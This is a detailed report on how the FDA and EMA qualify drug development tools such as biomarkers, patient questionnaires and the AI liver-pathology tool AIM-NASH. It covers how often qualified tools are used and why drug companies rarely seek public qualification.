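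Some new tools, such as organs-on-chips, fit none of these programs. An organ-on-a-chip is a small device that imitates the structure and function of a human organ. In 2020 the FDA started a pilot program for such tools, Innovative Science and Technology Approaches for New Drugs (ISTAND), and made it permanent in 2025. By then ISTAND had accepted eight submissions, according to Buckman-Garner and Thanh Hai in *FDA Advances Drug Development Innovation by Establishing ISTAND as Permanent Qualification Program*. Three were AI tools, two were ways to assess safety without animals, two were methods involving tissues, and one was a statistical approach. Acceptance meant only that these projects could proceed, and the FDA was still giving their developers feedback.

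### The European procedure

The EMA has qualified new methods since 2008. It considers only methods that many developers could use, so a company that wants a method just for its own drug has to ask for ordinary scientific advice instead. Under the EMA's *Qualification of novel methodologies (QoNM) for medicinal product development* (2026), a privately owned method is eligible if other developers will be able to buy access to it.

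An applicant can first ask for qualification advice on its early data and its plans for further studies. The EMA replies in a confidential letter and publishes only basic facts, such as the applicant's name and the proposed context of use. If the method is promising but not ready, the EMA may also offer to publish a letter of support.

When the evidence is ready, the applicant requests a qualification opinion. A team of at least five experts reviews the evidence, sends the applicant a list of issues and holds a meeting to discuss them. If the EMA's committee on human medicines is satisfied, the agency publishes a draft opinion with its assessment of the evidence and invites comments for six weeks. The committee then adopts a final opinion, which the EMA publishes with the comments and its replies. The standard timetable is 220 days, but applicants can ask for a pause to produce more data.

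If the evidence falls short, the applicant receives confidential advice instead of an opinion. This spares the applicant the embarrassment of a published refusal, but it also prevents other researchers from learning from what went wrong, which they can do when the FDA refuses a submission. The two agencies have no formal joint procedure, but each can send observers to the other's meetings.

### AIM-NASH and the reading of liver biopsies

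The AI system AIM-NASH has been through both procedures. It helps pathologists read liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, and the developer, PathAI, has since renamed the system AIM-MASH.

Investigators use biopsies to decide who can join these trials and whether the drug has worked. A pathologist grades fat and inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen ("ballooned") liver cells from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Pathologists often disagree. In PathAI's validation data, pairs of pathologists gave the same grade for inflammation only 45 percent of the time. Sponsors therefore often use two readers, with a third to settle disagreements, which takes more time.

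AIM-NASH works in two steps. First, neural networks label each pixel in a digital image of the slide, for example as fat or scar tissue. PathAI trained these networks on about 116,000 annotations by 76 pathologists. Other networks then turn the labeled image into grades. PathAI trained these on grades from ten liver specialists. The model also estimated each specialist's tendency to grade high or low, to remove this bias from its scores.

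The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) sets out the agreed context of use. A single central pathologist may use AIM-NASH as an aid in selecting patients and assessing outcomes from biopsies in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. The pathologist must confirm that the sample is usable, look for other abnormalities, and accept or reject each of the tool's four grades. The laboratory should scan the slides on an Aperio AT2 scanner. PathAI's original proposal did not mention the scanner or spell out that the pathologist could reject a grade.

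This comes close to qualifying a particular test. Pathologists were already using these grades, and the new element is AIM-NASH, PathAI's software for producing them. Any drug developer may use AIM-NASH, but only through PathAI, because the algorithm runs on the company's platform.

### How PathAI validated it

PathAI stopped changing the algorithm before validating it, which developers call locking. It first tested the algorithm without a pathologist's help, on 607 biopsy samples from three drug trials not used in training. Expert pathologists set the reference grades, with two reading each slide and a third breaking ties. Other pathologists read the slides individually, and PathAI compared how closely their grades and the algorithm's matched the reference grades.

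It measured agreement using weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. An error of two grades counts twice as much as an error of one. To pass, the software could score at most 0.1 below the individual pathologists, even at the unfavorable end of the 95 percent confidence interval. PathAI had discussed this margin with the EMA at the advice stage.

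PathAI also had about 150 of the slides scanned at three sites to see whether the software gave the same grades each time. The table shows these results as percentages, next to how often pairs of pathologists agreed.

| Feature | Software and panel (kappa) | Individual pathologists and panel (kappa) | Software across sites | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.68 | 0.72 | 86% | 70% |
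| Inflammation | 0.41 | 0.40 | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 0.60 | 0.43 | 91% | 56% |
| Scarring | 0.65 | 0.63 | 87% | 62% |

The software passed on all four features and was clearly better than the individual pathologists on ballooning. It only just passed on fat, where the confidence interval extended to 0.095 worse.

The EMA thought the software's agreement with the panel mattered more than the comparison with individual pathologists, because in trials AIM-NASH and one pathologist will replace the panel. The results are less impressive by that standard, with only moderate agreement on inflammation (a kappa of 0.41).

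The strongest evidence for AIM-NASH is its consistency. PathAI (2025) advertises the algorithm as 100 percent repeatable, and its grades did agree perfectly when the company ran it five times without rescanning the slide. But rescanning could change the grade. Agreement was 93 to 96 percent when the same operator used the same scanner on different days, and lower across sites. PathAI aimed to show that agreement across sites was significantly above 85 percent, but succeeded only for ballooning. Even so, the software was much more consistent than the pathologists.

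PathAI then tested pathologists working with the software, as they would in a trial. On fat and scarring, they did about as well as pathologists reading alone, and on inflammation and ballooning they did better. The company says it used more than 1,400 biopsies in its validation work. FDA (2025) is more cautious than PathAI, saying that readings made with AIM-NASH matched the expert consensus about as well as those of individual pathologists.

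The data had gaps. Only 21 of the samples the panel graded for scarring had no scarring, and only 15 of those it graded for inflammation had no inflammation. All the validation data came from the United States, so the EMA recommended including pathologists from other regions in any future studies. PathAI agreed to keep monitoring the system's performance, especially on the grades with few examples.

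The validation also does not show whether a better biopsy grade means that a patient will live longer or feel better. That depends on how good the grades are as a surrogate endpoint, regardless of who or what assigns them.

### What the pathologist still decides

In PathAI's proposed workflow, the pathologist checks the sample's quality and then reviews the software's grades. If the pathologist's own view is within one grade of the software's, the software's grade stands. If they differ by two grades, a second pathologist reviews the slide. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first one's grade is final.

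The pathologist is formally responsible for every grade, but this rule lets the software decide most close calls. A difference of one grade can matter a great deal, because MASH trials often count a one-stage reduction in scarring as a success. The EMA also worried that a trial would end up with software grades for most slides and human grades for the rejected ones. It advised drug developers to check whether a drug's apparent effect depends on which grades they use.

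So far, rejections have been very rare. This could mean that the software is usually right, or that pathologists are reluctant to overrule a grade they have already seen.

### Keeping the software fixed

The EMA's opinion applies only to the locked version of AIM-NASH. If PathAI makes a major change, such as retraining the system on substantial new data, it may have to seek qualification again. Even minor changes must be documented in each marketing application that relies on the system, so drug companies and reviewers still have some work to do on the tool for each drug.

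When the EMA issued the opinion, it had no procedure for updating opinions. Under its 2026 guidance, the developer of a qualified method can submit new validation data, and the agency may then publish an updated opinion. Companies that use the method must still show that it performed as the opinion describes, or that any changes did not affect its validity.

PathAI obtained the EMA's advice on its plans in 2021 and submitted its results in June 2023. The EMA published its draft opinion in December 2024 and adopted the final one on February 27, 2025. The FDA announced its own qualification on December 8, 2025, four to five years after the European advice. By then, the algorithm PathAI had submitted to the EMA was about two and a half years old.

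## What the records show about which route is used

People who work on qualification widely agree that most new tools never go through it, but they rarely give a number. FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) Qualification Programs* explains that sponsors have typically gathered enough data on their own to justify a tool, and may have to include the data in each application. *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026), a white paper from the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, states that "many" biomarkers gain acceptance within individual drug programs. AgencyIQ's *At Friends of Cancer Research meeting, excitement over novel cancer biomarkers* reports that the FDA's deputy commissioner Lowell Zeta acknowledged at the February 2026 meeting that larger companies often simply develop biomarkers as part of their drug programs.

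None of them cites a count. Researchers have instead counted how many tools enter and leave the qualification programs, and how often qualified tools appear in drug reviews and clinical trials.

### Biomarkers in the US program

In *Hurry Up and Wait*, Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public database of biomarker projects as of July 1, 2025. They work for Friends of Cancer Research, which wants the qualification program reformed. The FDA had accepted 61 of the 99 projects listed. Only eight had ended in qualification, the latest in 2018, and another 30 had not got past an accepted letter of intent.

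Many of the other requestors are probably still working on their plans, so eight out of 61 is not a success rate. Among projects with usable dates, the median time from an accepted letter to a submitted plan was 32 months. The FDA's reviews also ran well past its targets, taking a median of 6 months for letters and 14 months for plans.

Safety biomarkers made up 18 of the program's 61 accepted projects and four of its eight qualifications. Only five projects concerned surrogate endpoints, the biomarkers that can determine whether a drug gets approved. The FDA had accepted plans for three of those five but had not yet qualified any.

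In November and December 2025, the FDA qualified another three biomarkers, more than it had in the almost nine years since the Cures Act. One was glutamate dehydrogenase. The usual blood marker of liver injury also rises when muscle breaks down, so it can falsely suggest liver injury in patients with a muscle disease such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Glutamate dehydrogenase helps investigators distinguish liver injury from muscle breakdown, as the FDA explained when it announced the decision. The others were AIM-NASH and hip bone density. According to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*, bone density was the first surrogate endpoint qualified through the program.

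FDA (2026) published these totals for January 1, 2026, covering all its qualification programs, including ISTAND for unusual tools.

| Program | Projects with an accepted letter of intent | Projects with an accepted plan | Tools qualified to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 53 | 10 | 11 |
| Clinical outcome assessments | 57 | 10 | 8 |
| Animal models | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| ISTAND | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 129 | 22 | 20 |

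Of the 11 qualified biomarkers, five are for safety and one is a surrogate endpoint, according to AgencyIQ. The other five diagnose a disease, predict its course, or measure or monitor it.

Deo (2026) reported in *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* that the total had risen to 22 qualified tools by July 31, 2026, with 160 projects in development. Both additions were clinical outcome assessments. On August 18, the Critical Path Institute (C-Path, 2026) announced the qualification of a questionnaire about fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis. That makes 22 or 23 tools, depending on whether the July figure already included the questionnaire.

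The official records disagree in small ways. FDA's *21st Century Cures Act Report Regarding the Qualification Process* covers the law's first five years, to December 2021. It counts 118 letters of intent, 63 of which the FDA accepted, and lists six qualified tools. Two of the six are biomarkers, but only one is consistent with the dates Collins and colleagues give. The report also omits a heart failure questionnaire that the FDA qualified in 2020. The number of qualified tools is small either way, so a single tool can noticeably change a percentage.

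### Clinical outcome assessments

A new tool can also go unused after the FDA qualifies it. In *Has FDA's Drug Development Tools Qualification Program Improved Drug Development?*, Yang, Bousnina and colleagues (2025) examined how many clinical outcome assessments got through the program and what happened to them afterwards. The study comes from Genentech, a drug company owned by Roche. Two of its authors also joined the working group behind the Friends of Cancer Research white paper, so the program's published critics are not entirely independent of one another.

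Yang and colleagues found 86 assessments in the FDA's records as of October 10, 2024. The FDA had made final decisions on eight, qualifying seven and refusing one. All seven were questionnaires for patients, submitted before the Cures Act became law in 2016. Qualification took six years on average.

The researchers then searched the FDA's published drug reviews for the seven questionnaires and found three of them, in the reviews of 11 medicines. The questionnaire was always a secondary or exploratory endpoint. A trial's primary endpoint is the main test of whether the drug works. A secondary endpoint can support a further claim, such as that patients felt better, while an exploratory one mostly informs later research. Only one of the seven appeared on any drug's label.

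Even the figure of 11 medicines overstates what qualification achieved. According to Yang and colleagues' chronology, four of the 11 used a questionnaire before the FDA had qualified it, leaving seven that used one after qualification.

The FDA's letters partly explain the absence of primary endpoints. They qualified the questionnaires for exploratory use and asked for further work on how well they performed, so a company could not cite a letter as agreement that a questionnaire was good enough for its primary endpoint. Yang and colleagues also point out that none of the questionnaires appears in the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints, but this is weak evidence against the program, because that table is for biomarkers.

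A questionnaire used as an endpoint has to detect change in a patient over time, and researchers need to know how large a change matters. The fatigue questionnaire that the FDA qualified in 2026 came with this kind of evidence. C-Path described it as the first of its consortium's six qualified assessments to include such evidence. April Naegeli of Eli Lilly, who co-chaired the working group, expects companies to need less new evidence when they propose it for a trial. It is too early to tell whether companies will use it more than the earlier questionnaires.

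Yang and colleagues searched only medicines the FDA had approved, so their search would miss a questionnaire that a company used for a drug that failed. The FDA qualified most of the seven questionnaires between 2017 and 2020, and a company that adopted one then might not have finished its trials by 2024. When a questionnaire is missing from a review, the search does not show whether the company never proposed it or the FDA advised against it.

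### KCCQ, a questionnaire in use before it was qualified

The heart failure questionnaire missing from the FDA's five-year report is the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire (KCCQ). It asks patients how often they have symptoms, how much the symptoms bother them, and how the disease limits their physical and social activities and affects their quality of life. Cardiologist John Spertus and colleagues published it in 2000. Spertus submitted it for qualification in December 2015, and the FDA qualified it in April 2020.

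By then, companies had been using it in drug trials for well over a decade. Yang and colleagues traced its appearances in FDA reviews:

| Year | Drug | Role of KCCQ |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Eplerenone | Additional measure of effectiveness |
| 2015 | Sacubitril/valsartan | Exploratory |
| 2015 | Ivabradine | Secondary endpoint |
| 2019 | Tafamidis | Secondary endpoint, on the label |
| 2020 | Dapagliflozin | Secondary endpoint |
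| *April 2020* | *The FDA qualifies KCCQ* | |
| 2021 | Vericiguat | Exploratory |
| 2022 | Empagliflozin | Exploratory |
| 2022 | Mavacamten | Secondary endpoint, on the label |
| 2023 | Sotagliflozin | Secondary endpoint, on the label |

This list shows no clear effect of qualification. KCCQ was sometimes an exploratory endpoint and sometimes a secondary one both before and after 2020, and it had already reached one drug's label without being qualified. The FDA was more cautious in its letter than in practice. It qualified KCCQ as a measure that needed further development, although review divisions had already accepted it as a secondary endpoint for several drugs.

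The FDA's device center, which has a separate qualification program for tools used in developing medical devices, reached a different decision on the same questionnaire. It qualified KCCQ as a primary or secondary endpoint, including in the main trials of a device. So a company testing a heart device can cite a public decision that KCCQ is suitable for its main endpoint, but a company testing a heart drug cannot and still has to settle the matter with its review division. The two centers may have had good reasons to ask for different evidence.

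The drug center has not updated KCCQ's qualification to reflect its later use. Yang and colleagues found no clear process for turning a qualified "measure" into an accepted primary or secondary endpoint.

### EXACT and its unqualified rival

KCCQ did well without qualification, while the EXACT questionnaire was qualified but made little progress. EXACT, the Exacerbations of Chronic Pulmonary Disease Tool, is named for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease in which breathing gradually becomes harder and patients have sudden flare-ups. The research company Evidera developed it through the program, and in January 2014 it became the first of the seven questionnaires to qualify.

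Yang and colleagues found it in the reviews of three COPD drugs. It was an exploratory endpoint for glycopyrrolate in 2017 and for a combination of aclidinium and formoterol in 2019. In 2020 it was a secondary endpoint for a combination of budesonide, glycopyrrolate and formoterol.

The company developing the aclidinium combination asked the FDA whether it could use EXACT as a secondary endpoint. The agency replied that exploratory use was best for the time being, because symptom questionnaires were generally not reliable in patients with moderate to severe disease. Yang and colleagues say in one part of their paper that this exchange was about EXACT, and in another that it was about E-RS, a second qualified COPD questionnaire from Evidera that the company also used in its trials.

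None of the three labels mentions EXACT, but all three include results from the St. George's Respiratory Questionnaire, which the FDA has never qualified. The agency was therefore willing to include results from a patient questionnaire on a COPD drug's label without requiring qualification first.

EXACT's context of use helps explain what looks like a serious failure of the program. The FDA had qualified it for measuring the symptoms of acute bacterial flare-ups of chronic bronchitis in outpatients, but the three drugs are for long-term treatment of COPD. E-RS was a closer match because its context of use covers patients with stable COPD, but the FDA had qualified it only for exploratory use. In both cases the agency's advice was consistent with what it had qualified. The companies needed a tool that could support a larger claim, and the St. George's questionnaire already had a long record.

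### Who asks for qualification

Drug companies rarely apply on their own. Yang and colleagues found that public-private partnerships had submitted 37 of the 86 clinical outcome assessments and academics had submitted 36. The private sector, which included companies that develop questionnaires as well as drug companies, had submitted only 13.

The Critical Path Institute made 19 submissions, more than any other requestor. It brings together drug companies, academics, patient groups and regulators to develop tools that all of them can use. Drug companies therefore take part in more qualification projects than the number of private submissions suggests. The institute reports that 56 percent of its funding is public money from the FDA and its parent department.

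The three biomarkers from late 2025 follow a similar pattern. A Critical Path Institute consortium led the work on glutamate dehydrogenase, according to C-Path (2025). The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), another nonprofit, backed the bone density project and announced its qualification. FNIH expects the qualification to spare companies very long trials that count fractures (FNIH, 2025). PathAI is a company, but it sells AIM-NASH to drug developers and has no drug of its own to get approved.

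A separate April 2025 paper by Shahzad and Stern, two researchers at Harvard Medical School, examines the participants in the US biomarker program. AgencyIQ groups it with the other studies that found problems with the program's speed.

Interest in qualifying clinical outcome assessments has fallen. *Update on FDA's COA Qualification Program* (Reasner, Sekar and Bent, 2026) reports that the FDA received 40 letters of intent in 2019 and 2020 combined, and 40 more over the next five years. ISTAND, by contrast, is growing. It had 16 projects in development in January 2026 and 27 in July, although the FDA has yet to qualify one. By April, ISTAND had recorded 97 submissions, 62 of them for alternatives to existing methods such as animal tests, and it had accepted technologies from large drug companies, among others.

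### The European record

Staff of the European Medicines Agency have published a similar study with access to the agency's internal files. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* (Hendrikse, Llinares Garcia and colleagues, 2022) identified 77 biomarker qualification procedures that started between 2008 and 2020. Nine led to a public opinion, one on biomarkers of kidney damage in animal studies and eight on biomarkers used in people.

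Companies started 36 of the 77 procedures, and consortia or foundations started 41. The companies' share was much larger than in the US program for clinical outcome assessments. But 20 of the 36 company procedures each concerned a specific drug program. Many companies were therefore using the qualification procedure to get advice on their own products. Consortia were far more likely to start a follow-up procedure, accounting for 15 of the 18.

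Records of the agency's Innovation Task Force, which holds informal early meetings with developers, are a rare source of evidence on how developers choose between the two routes. Hendrikse and colleagues found 41 meetings about biomarkers and could link 12 of them to a later formal procedure. Six led to scientific advice on a particular drug and seven to a qualification procedure; one led to both. All the applicants that chose scientific advice were companies, even though the task force had referred them to qualification. Four of the seven qualification procedures came from consortia that the European Union and the drug industry funded together. These numbers are small, but they support the view that companies prefer to discuss a biomarker as part of their own drug program. In one of the advice procedures, the agency's committee endorsed a measure of lung function as a primary endpoint for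 cystic fibrosis trials, so scientific advice could lead to acceptance for an important use.

Between 2011 and 2012, Bristol-Myers Squibb obtained three of the nine public qualification opinions to support its own development of avagacestat, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The opinions covered biomarkers for choosing trial participants: low levels of one form of the protein amyloid beta together with high levels of the protein tau in spinal fluid, and brain scans showing amyloid deposits. The title of the first opinion includes the drug's code name.

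The company made little use of them. It ran two phase 2 trials of avagacestat. Only one selected patients with related criteria, and it had begun in 2009, before the first qualification procedure. In November 2012 the company stopped developing the drug because the trials had not shown the effectiveness it wanted. The opinions remained public, so other companies could still rely on them. If the agency had accepted the biomarkers only in confidential advice on avagacestat, its conclusions would probably have stayed in the company's files.

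Hendrikse and colleagues then searched a public registry for trials that used the qualified biomarkers. They found 28 Alzheimer's trials that selected patients by amyloid beta or tau in spinal fluid, and 26 of these trials began after the first opinion. Only six of the 28 used the combination the agency had qualified, low amyloid beta with high tau. Thirteen used a ratio of the two proteins, which the agency had discussed but not qualified. Others used only one protein or a different combination.

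Trials also departed from the qualified use of other biomarkers. Under the European opinion on total kidney volume, investigators should combine it with factors such as age and kidney function, but none of the eight trials in the registry did so. For COPD, the agency qualified changes in fibrinogen, a blood protein, but all three trials used a single measurement at the start.

Some of this is because the opinions were vague. The Alzheimer's opinion, for example, did not define "low" or "high", so each trial had to choose its own cutoffs. Hendrikse and colleagues also acknowledge that a use that differs from the opinion may be scientifically sound. Some trials in a public registry may not have been meant to support an application, so their investigators would have had no reason to follow the agency's wording. The study shows that trials use qualified biomarkers, but the registry can't show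 whether investigators chose them because of the opinion or because other Alzheimer's researchers were already using them.

### The missing denominator

All these studies start from the qualification programs. Calculating the share of novel tools that bypass those programs would also require the number of novel tools regulators have accepted within drug applications, which nobody has published. Collins and colleagues write that development within a drug program is the most common route for novel biomarkers, but their data cover only qualification.

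The firmest evidence available on which route is used covers only surrogate endpoints. Of the new drug approvals from 2010 to 2012, 45 percent relied on a surrogate endpoint. None of them can have relied on a qualified one, because the FDA did not qualify any until December 2025. But many of the surrogates were old and familiar, like blood pressure, so companies could rely on precedent.

A second partial count comes from FDA's *Assessment of the Use of Patient Experience Data in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), which the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton prepared. It examined the reviews of all 315 new molecules and biologics that the FDA approved between February 2021 and December 2025. Of these reviews, 230 mentioned data on patients' experiences, and about 185 of those (80 percent) mentioned outcomes that patients reported themselves. Labels for 91 of the products mentioned patient experience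 data of some kind.

Yang and colleagues, whose search ended in October 2024, found only four medicines from 2021 onward whose FDA reviews included a qualified questionnaire. The two studies cover slightly different periods and kinds of approval, so dividing four by 185 would not give an accurate share. Even so, the great majority of patient questionnaires in FDA reviews must be unqualified. However, the assessment counts mentions, and a reviewer can mention a questionnaire without relying on it. It also does not separate new questionnaires from ones that companies have used for decades.

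A rough comparison for Europe shows that companies bring more biomarkers to the agency through advice on their own drugs than through qualification. Huber and colleagues examined 45 scientific advice procedures, an average of 15 a year, that covered only biomarkers for selecting patients. Qualification procedures for biomarkers of every kind averaged about six a year. But some of the biomarkers in the advice procedures were well established, and the agency's committee often disputed companies' views of the biomarkers.

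None of these counts covers only novel tools. But the FDA has qualified only about 22 tools since it started its biomarker program in 2007, so most novel tools bypassed qualification if it accepted more than 22 in other ways over those almost two decades. If just one in ten of the 315 products it approved from 2021 to 2025 relied on a new biomarker, questionnaire or other tool, those five years alone would be enough. Some tools, like KCCQ, would belong in both groups, because review divisions accepted them before the FDA qualified them.

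Most novel tools therefore very likely bypass qualification, and most surrogate endpoints certainly did before December 2025. No one can yet say whether the share is 60 percent or 95 percent. The available counts also don't show how many of the tools outside the program gained acceptance through one company's application and how many through precedent, as minimal residual disease did in myeloma.

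The records may also understate how much companies use qualified tools. Five of the 11 qualified biomarkers are for safety, including a panel that helps detect kidney injury in phase 1 trials with healthy volunteers. A company might stop raising the dose because of the panel's results, and a review written years later might give this little attention. If the company dropped the drug instead, there would be no approval to record the panel's use.

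Someone could make a direct count for approved drugs by reading the FDA's reviews, picking out each tool that was new to the agency, and recording why the reviewers accepted it. Booz Allen Hamilton had access to the unredacted reviews of 800 applications, including those for the 315 new products, but it recorded only where the reviews mentioned patient experience data and what type it was.

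## Why drug companies rarely seek public qualification

When several companies need the same biomarker, a single public decision to qualify it could spare most of them from proving that it works. Companies rarely ask for one, and the usual explanation is that they have too little to gain. The company that applies pays for evidence that its rivals can use, and the FDA publishes much of it. The decision may come too late for the company's own drug. Even after the biomarker is qualified, the review division may want more data, or the qualified use may not match the company's trial. Results from an unproven biomarker could also make the drug look worse.

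Most of the evidence for this explanation is testimony from drug company staff, former officials and toolmakers, many of whom want the program reformed. A few of the reasons they give apply equally to product-specific acceptance, so those reasons can't explain why companies prefer it.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, five companies are developing drugs for the same disease and need the same tool. Each could prove the tool in its own application for $8 million, or $40 million in total. Qualifying it would cost $30 million, because the evidence has to be good enough for all five drugs, so together the companies would save $10 million.

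No company will do this alone. It would spend $30 million instead of $8 million, and its four rivals would save $8 million each.

They could form a consortium and split the bill, so that each pays $6 million and saves $2 million. But if one company stays out and the other four go ahead, it pays nothing and saves the full $8 million. The remaining members then pay more:

| Companies sharing the cost | Cost to each | Compared with proving the tool alone |
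|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6 million | Saves $2 million |
| 4 | $7.5 million | Saves $0.5 million |
| 3 | $10 million | Loses $2 million |
| 1 | $30 million | Loses $22 million |

Every company therefore hopes the others will go ahead without it, and once two have left, the other three are better off giving up. A consortium of four could still hold together, because each member knows that if it left, the project would collapse and it would have to pay $8 million. But the five companies would first have to agree on which of them gets the free ride. The negotiations could easily cost the other four more than the half million dollars each would save.

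Delay makes this worse, because even the full consortium is no longer worthwhile if waiting for the decision costs each company more than $2 million. A drug with sales of $365 million a year brings in $1 million a day, so a delay of more than two days would exceed that limit if the company never recovers the lost sales.

The result depends on how many companies need the tool. If 20 did, each could pay $1.5 million, and the consortium could continue even if many left. If only three did, they would spend $24 million in total proving it separately, so qualifying it would waste money. The argument is therefore strongest for an expensive tool that a handful of companies want.

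### One company pays and its rivals benefit

The 2026 white paper from Friends of Cancer Research describes the same problem. Individual sponsors or consortia bear the costs, while the evidence becomes broadly available. AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities* calls this "a market failure of sorts" that the qualification program was meant to address. It quotes Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug center, who said in 2016 that no one is really in charge of developing biomarkers.

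Michael Montalto was PathAI's chief scientific officer and helped take AIM-NASH through qualification. He now works for the drug company Amgen. He told a Friends of Cancer Research meeting in early 2026 that sponsors are not in the business of developing drug development tools (reported by Pink Sheet). A drug company earns its money from drugs, and the law gives a requestor no exclusive period for its biomarker and no fee when others use it.

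The best objection is that rivals also benefit from product-specific acceptance. The first companies to use EGFR status in lung cancer made it easier for later ones to do the same, and Denali's success with heparan sulfate may help its competitors. A company that needs a biomarker for its own drug also has to pay for much of the evidence anyway, so its decision should depend on the extra cost of qualifying the biomarker for everyone.

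Rivals gain less from product-specific acceptance than from public qualification, because they can't see the underlying data. BIO (2015), a trade association for biotechnology companies, complained in a paper for Congress that sponsors had to justify biomarkers accepted this way again each time they used them, often with additional data. This burdens the industry as a whole but helps the first company to get a biomarker accepted.

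### The FDA publishes the evidence

A company's submission can reveal how it measures a biomarker, which patients it is studying and how far development has progressed. Much of this stays confidential in an ordinary drug application. The working group lists protecting proprietary data as one advantage of product-specific acceptance.

Toolmakers have the same worry. Tala Fakhouri, who used to oversee data science and AI policy at the FDA's drug center, told the 2026 meeting that academic groups and small technology companies don't want to publish information about their tools. Their caution is reasonable if their software is all they have to sell.

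Disclosure may deter companies less than this suggests. The FDA can withhold some trade secrets, and it doesn't always publish everything the law seems to require. The working group asked the agency to go beyond executive summaries and post the submissions themselves, along with its questions to requestors and their answers. Ten of the group's 19 members came from drug companies, and they probably wouldn't have asked for more disclosure if it were the main reason companies stayed away. However, they may have been more interested in reading others' submissions than in publishing their own.

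In Europe, companies started almost half of the EMA's biomarker qualification procedures, in which the advice is confidential. This is some indirect evidence that companies are more willing to take part when they can keep the details private, although many of them mainly wanted advice on their own drugs.

### The proprietary pathway that Congress dropped

Congress considered offering companies more secrecy. John Stone, who helped lead work on the Cures Act as a House committee staffer, recalled that earlier versions of the bill included a separate, proprietary pathway. Industry favored it, but the FDA opposed it because of the resources it would need. Stone thought some of the excitement about qualification faded after the pathway was dropped.

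The first public draft, the House of Representatives' *21st Century Cures Act* (discussion draft, January 2015), shows how a more confidential system might have worked. The FDA would have had to publish which surrogate endpoints it had qualified, their qualified uses, and a summary of the evidence only if the requestor consented. Yet the draft allowed "any person" to use a qualified endpoint, so a rival could have had a right to rely on an endpoint without any sure way of finding out about it.

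The draft also set short deadlines. The FDA and the requestor had 90 days to agree on what data would be enough, and the FDA then usually had 60 days from receiving the data to decide. The draft did not change companies' confidential discussions about their own drugs.

BIO wanted something closer to the separate pathway Stone described. In February 2015 it proposed that a single sponsor could qualify a biomarker for use only in its own drug program, with safeguards for confidential information. BIO also complained that product-specific acceptance was unpredictable, that the FDA offices advising review divisions had no deadlines, and that sponsors could not bring in outside experts. Its proposal would have given sponsors the deadlines and experts of a reformed qualification program without making them share the result.

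A revised draft in April required the FDA to publish submissions and their data, as the final law does. The FDA's objection about resources was plausible. During the debate, the agency estimated that reviewing one qualification package could take about as much work as reviewing a drug application with clinical data, according to Pink Sheet's *Biomarker Qualification Costs As Much As Application Review, FDA Says*. Under a proprietary pathway, the FDA could have had to do that much work for a single company.

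Losing the pathway in BIO's version may explain why the industry became less enthusiastic about the law, but it doesn't explain why there are so few public qualifications. If Congress had adopted that version, companies might have used the pathway a great deal, but they would have qualified biomarkers only for their own drugs, not for public use.

### Qualification takes longer than the drug can wait

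Clinical trials of a new drug typically take six or seven years, and a company wants to settle its main endpoint before phase 3. The seven qualified questionnaires that Yang and colleagues studied took an average of six years to qualify, and AIM-NASH took about five. A company that applied when it began clinical trials might not get an answer until they were nearly over.

Surrogate endpoints, which could save companies the most time, are particularly slow to qualify. According to the working group, requestors took a median of 47 months to get from an accepted letter of intent to a qualification plan, 15 months longer than for biomarkers as a whole. They then have to run the studies in the plan and wait for two FDA reviews.

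Montalto said toolmakers have no assurance that their tools will still have a market after five years, because the technology changes so quickly.

Companies often start biomarker work too late, which adds to the difficulty. Pink Sheet's *Biomarker Work Needs To Start Early In Drug Development Programs* reports that FDA officials and industry scientists agreed on this at a meeting. John Wagner of Koneksa Health, a company that develops digital biomarkers, said that a new brain-imaging biomarker can be a development program of its own and has to begin years before the drug's clinical work. Nicole Gormley, who headed one of the FDA's blood cancer divisions, said that sponsors hesitate to approach the agency before they have everything ready. If they wait too long, the trial may not collect the right data, and then nobody can validate the biomarker afterwards.

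Requestors spend years gathering data, so the FDA is not responsible for much of the time qualification takes. A biomarker that needs long studies would also need them if a company proposed it within a drug application.

A company could get a biomarker accepted for its own drug first and apply for qualification after the drug is approved. By then it would have the data, and delay would no longer matter. So the slowness of qualification explains why companies don't rely on it during development, but not why they don't seek it later. They more likely don't seek it later because they no longer need the biomarker, and qualifying it would help rivals who do.

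### The review division may still ask for more

The working group reports that companies are unsure whether review divisions will rely on a qualified biomarker or ask for further evidence in each application. They are especially unsure when their planned use is near the limits of the qualified use.

In the invented example, even a modest request would eliminate the five companies' savings if it made each of them spend another $2 million on the tool after qualifying it.

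But the working group describes uncertainty and gives no example of a division refusing to rely on a biomarker within its qualified use. It notes instead that qualified questionnaires rarely serve as primary endpoints, but the FDA had qualified those questionnaires only for exploratory use.

At a December 2025 meeting on the next user-fee agreement, some participants praised the qualification program for working with review divisions to ensure that the divisions use qualified biomarkers. Companies may still be right to worry, because with only 11 qualified biomarkers, they can find hardly any examples of how the division reviewing their drug has treated one.

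The doubt can discourage applications even if it is unfounded. A company must discuss its trial with its review division anyway, so it may prefer to ask about the biomarker there and get an answer from the people who will judge its drug.

### The qualified use may not fit

The FDA may qualify a biomarker for a narrower use than the requestor wanted, as it did with total kidney volume. The working group warns that after a long process, a sponsor may end up with a context of use that doesn't match its plans. Widening that context of use can mean repeating much of the process.

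The sponsor's plans may also change. Suppose a company seeks qualification of a biomarker for patients with early disease, and its phase 2 trial then shows that the drug works better in advanced disease. In talks with its review division, the company can change the proposed use of the biomarker along with the rest of the trial. A qualification project has to serve other companies too, so the company can't change it to suit one drug's results.

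A poor fit also leaves fewer companies to share the cost. If the use suits only three of the five companies in the example, qualification costs $30 million but saves them only $24 million in total.

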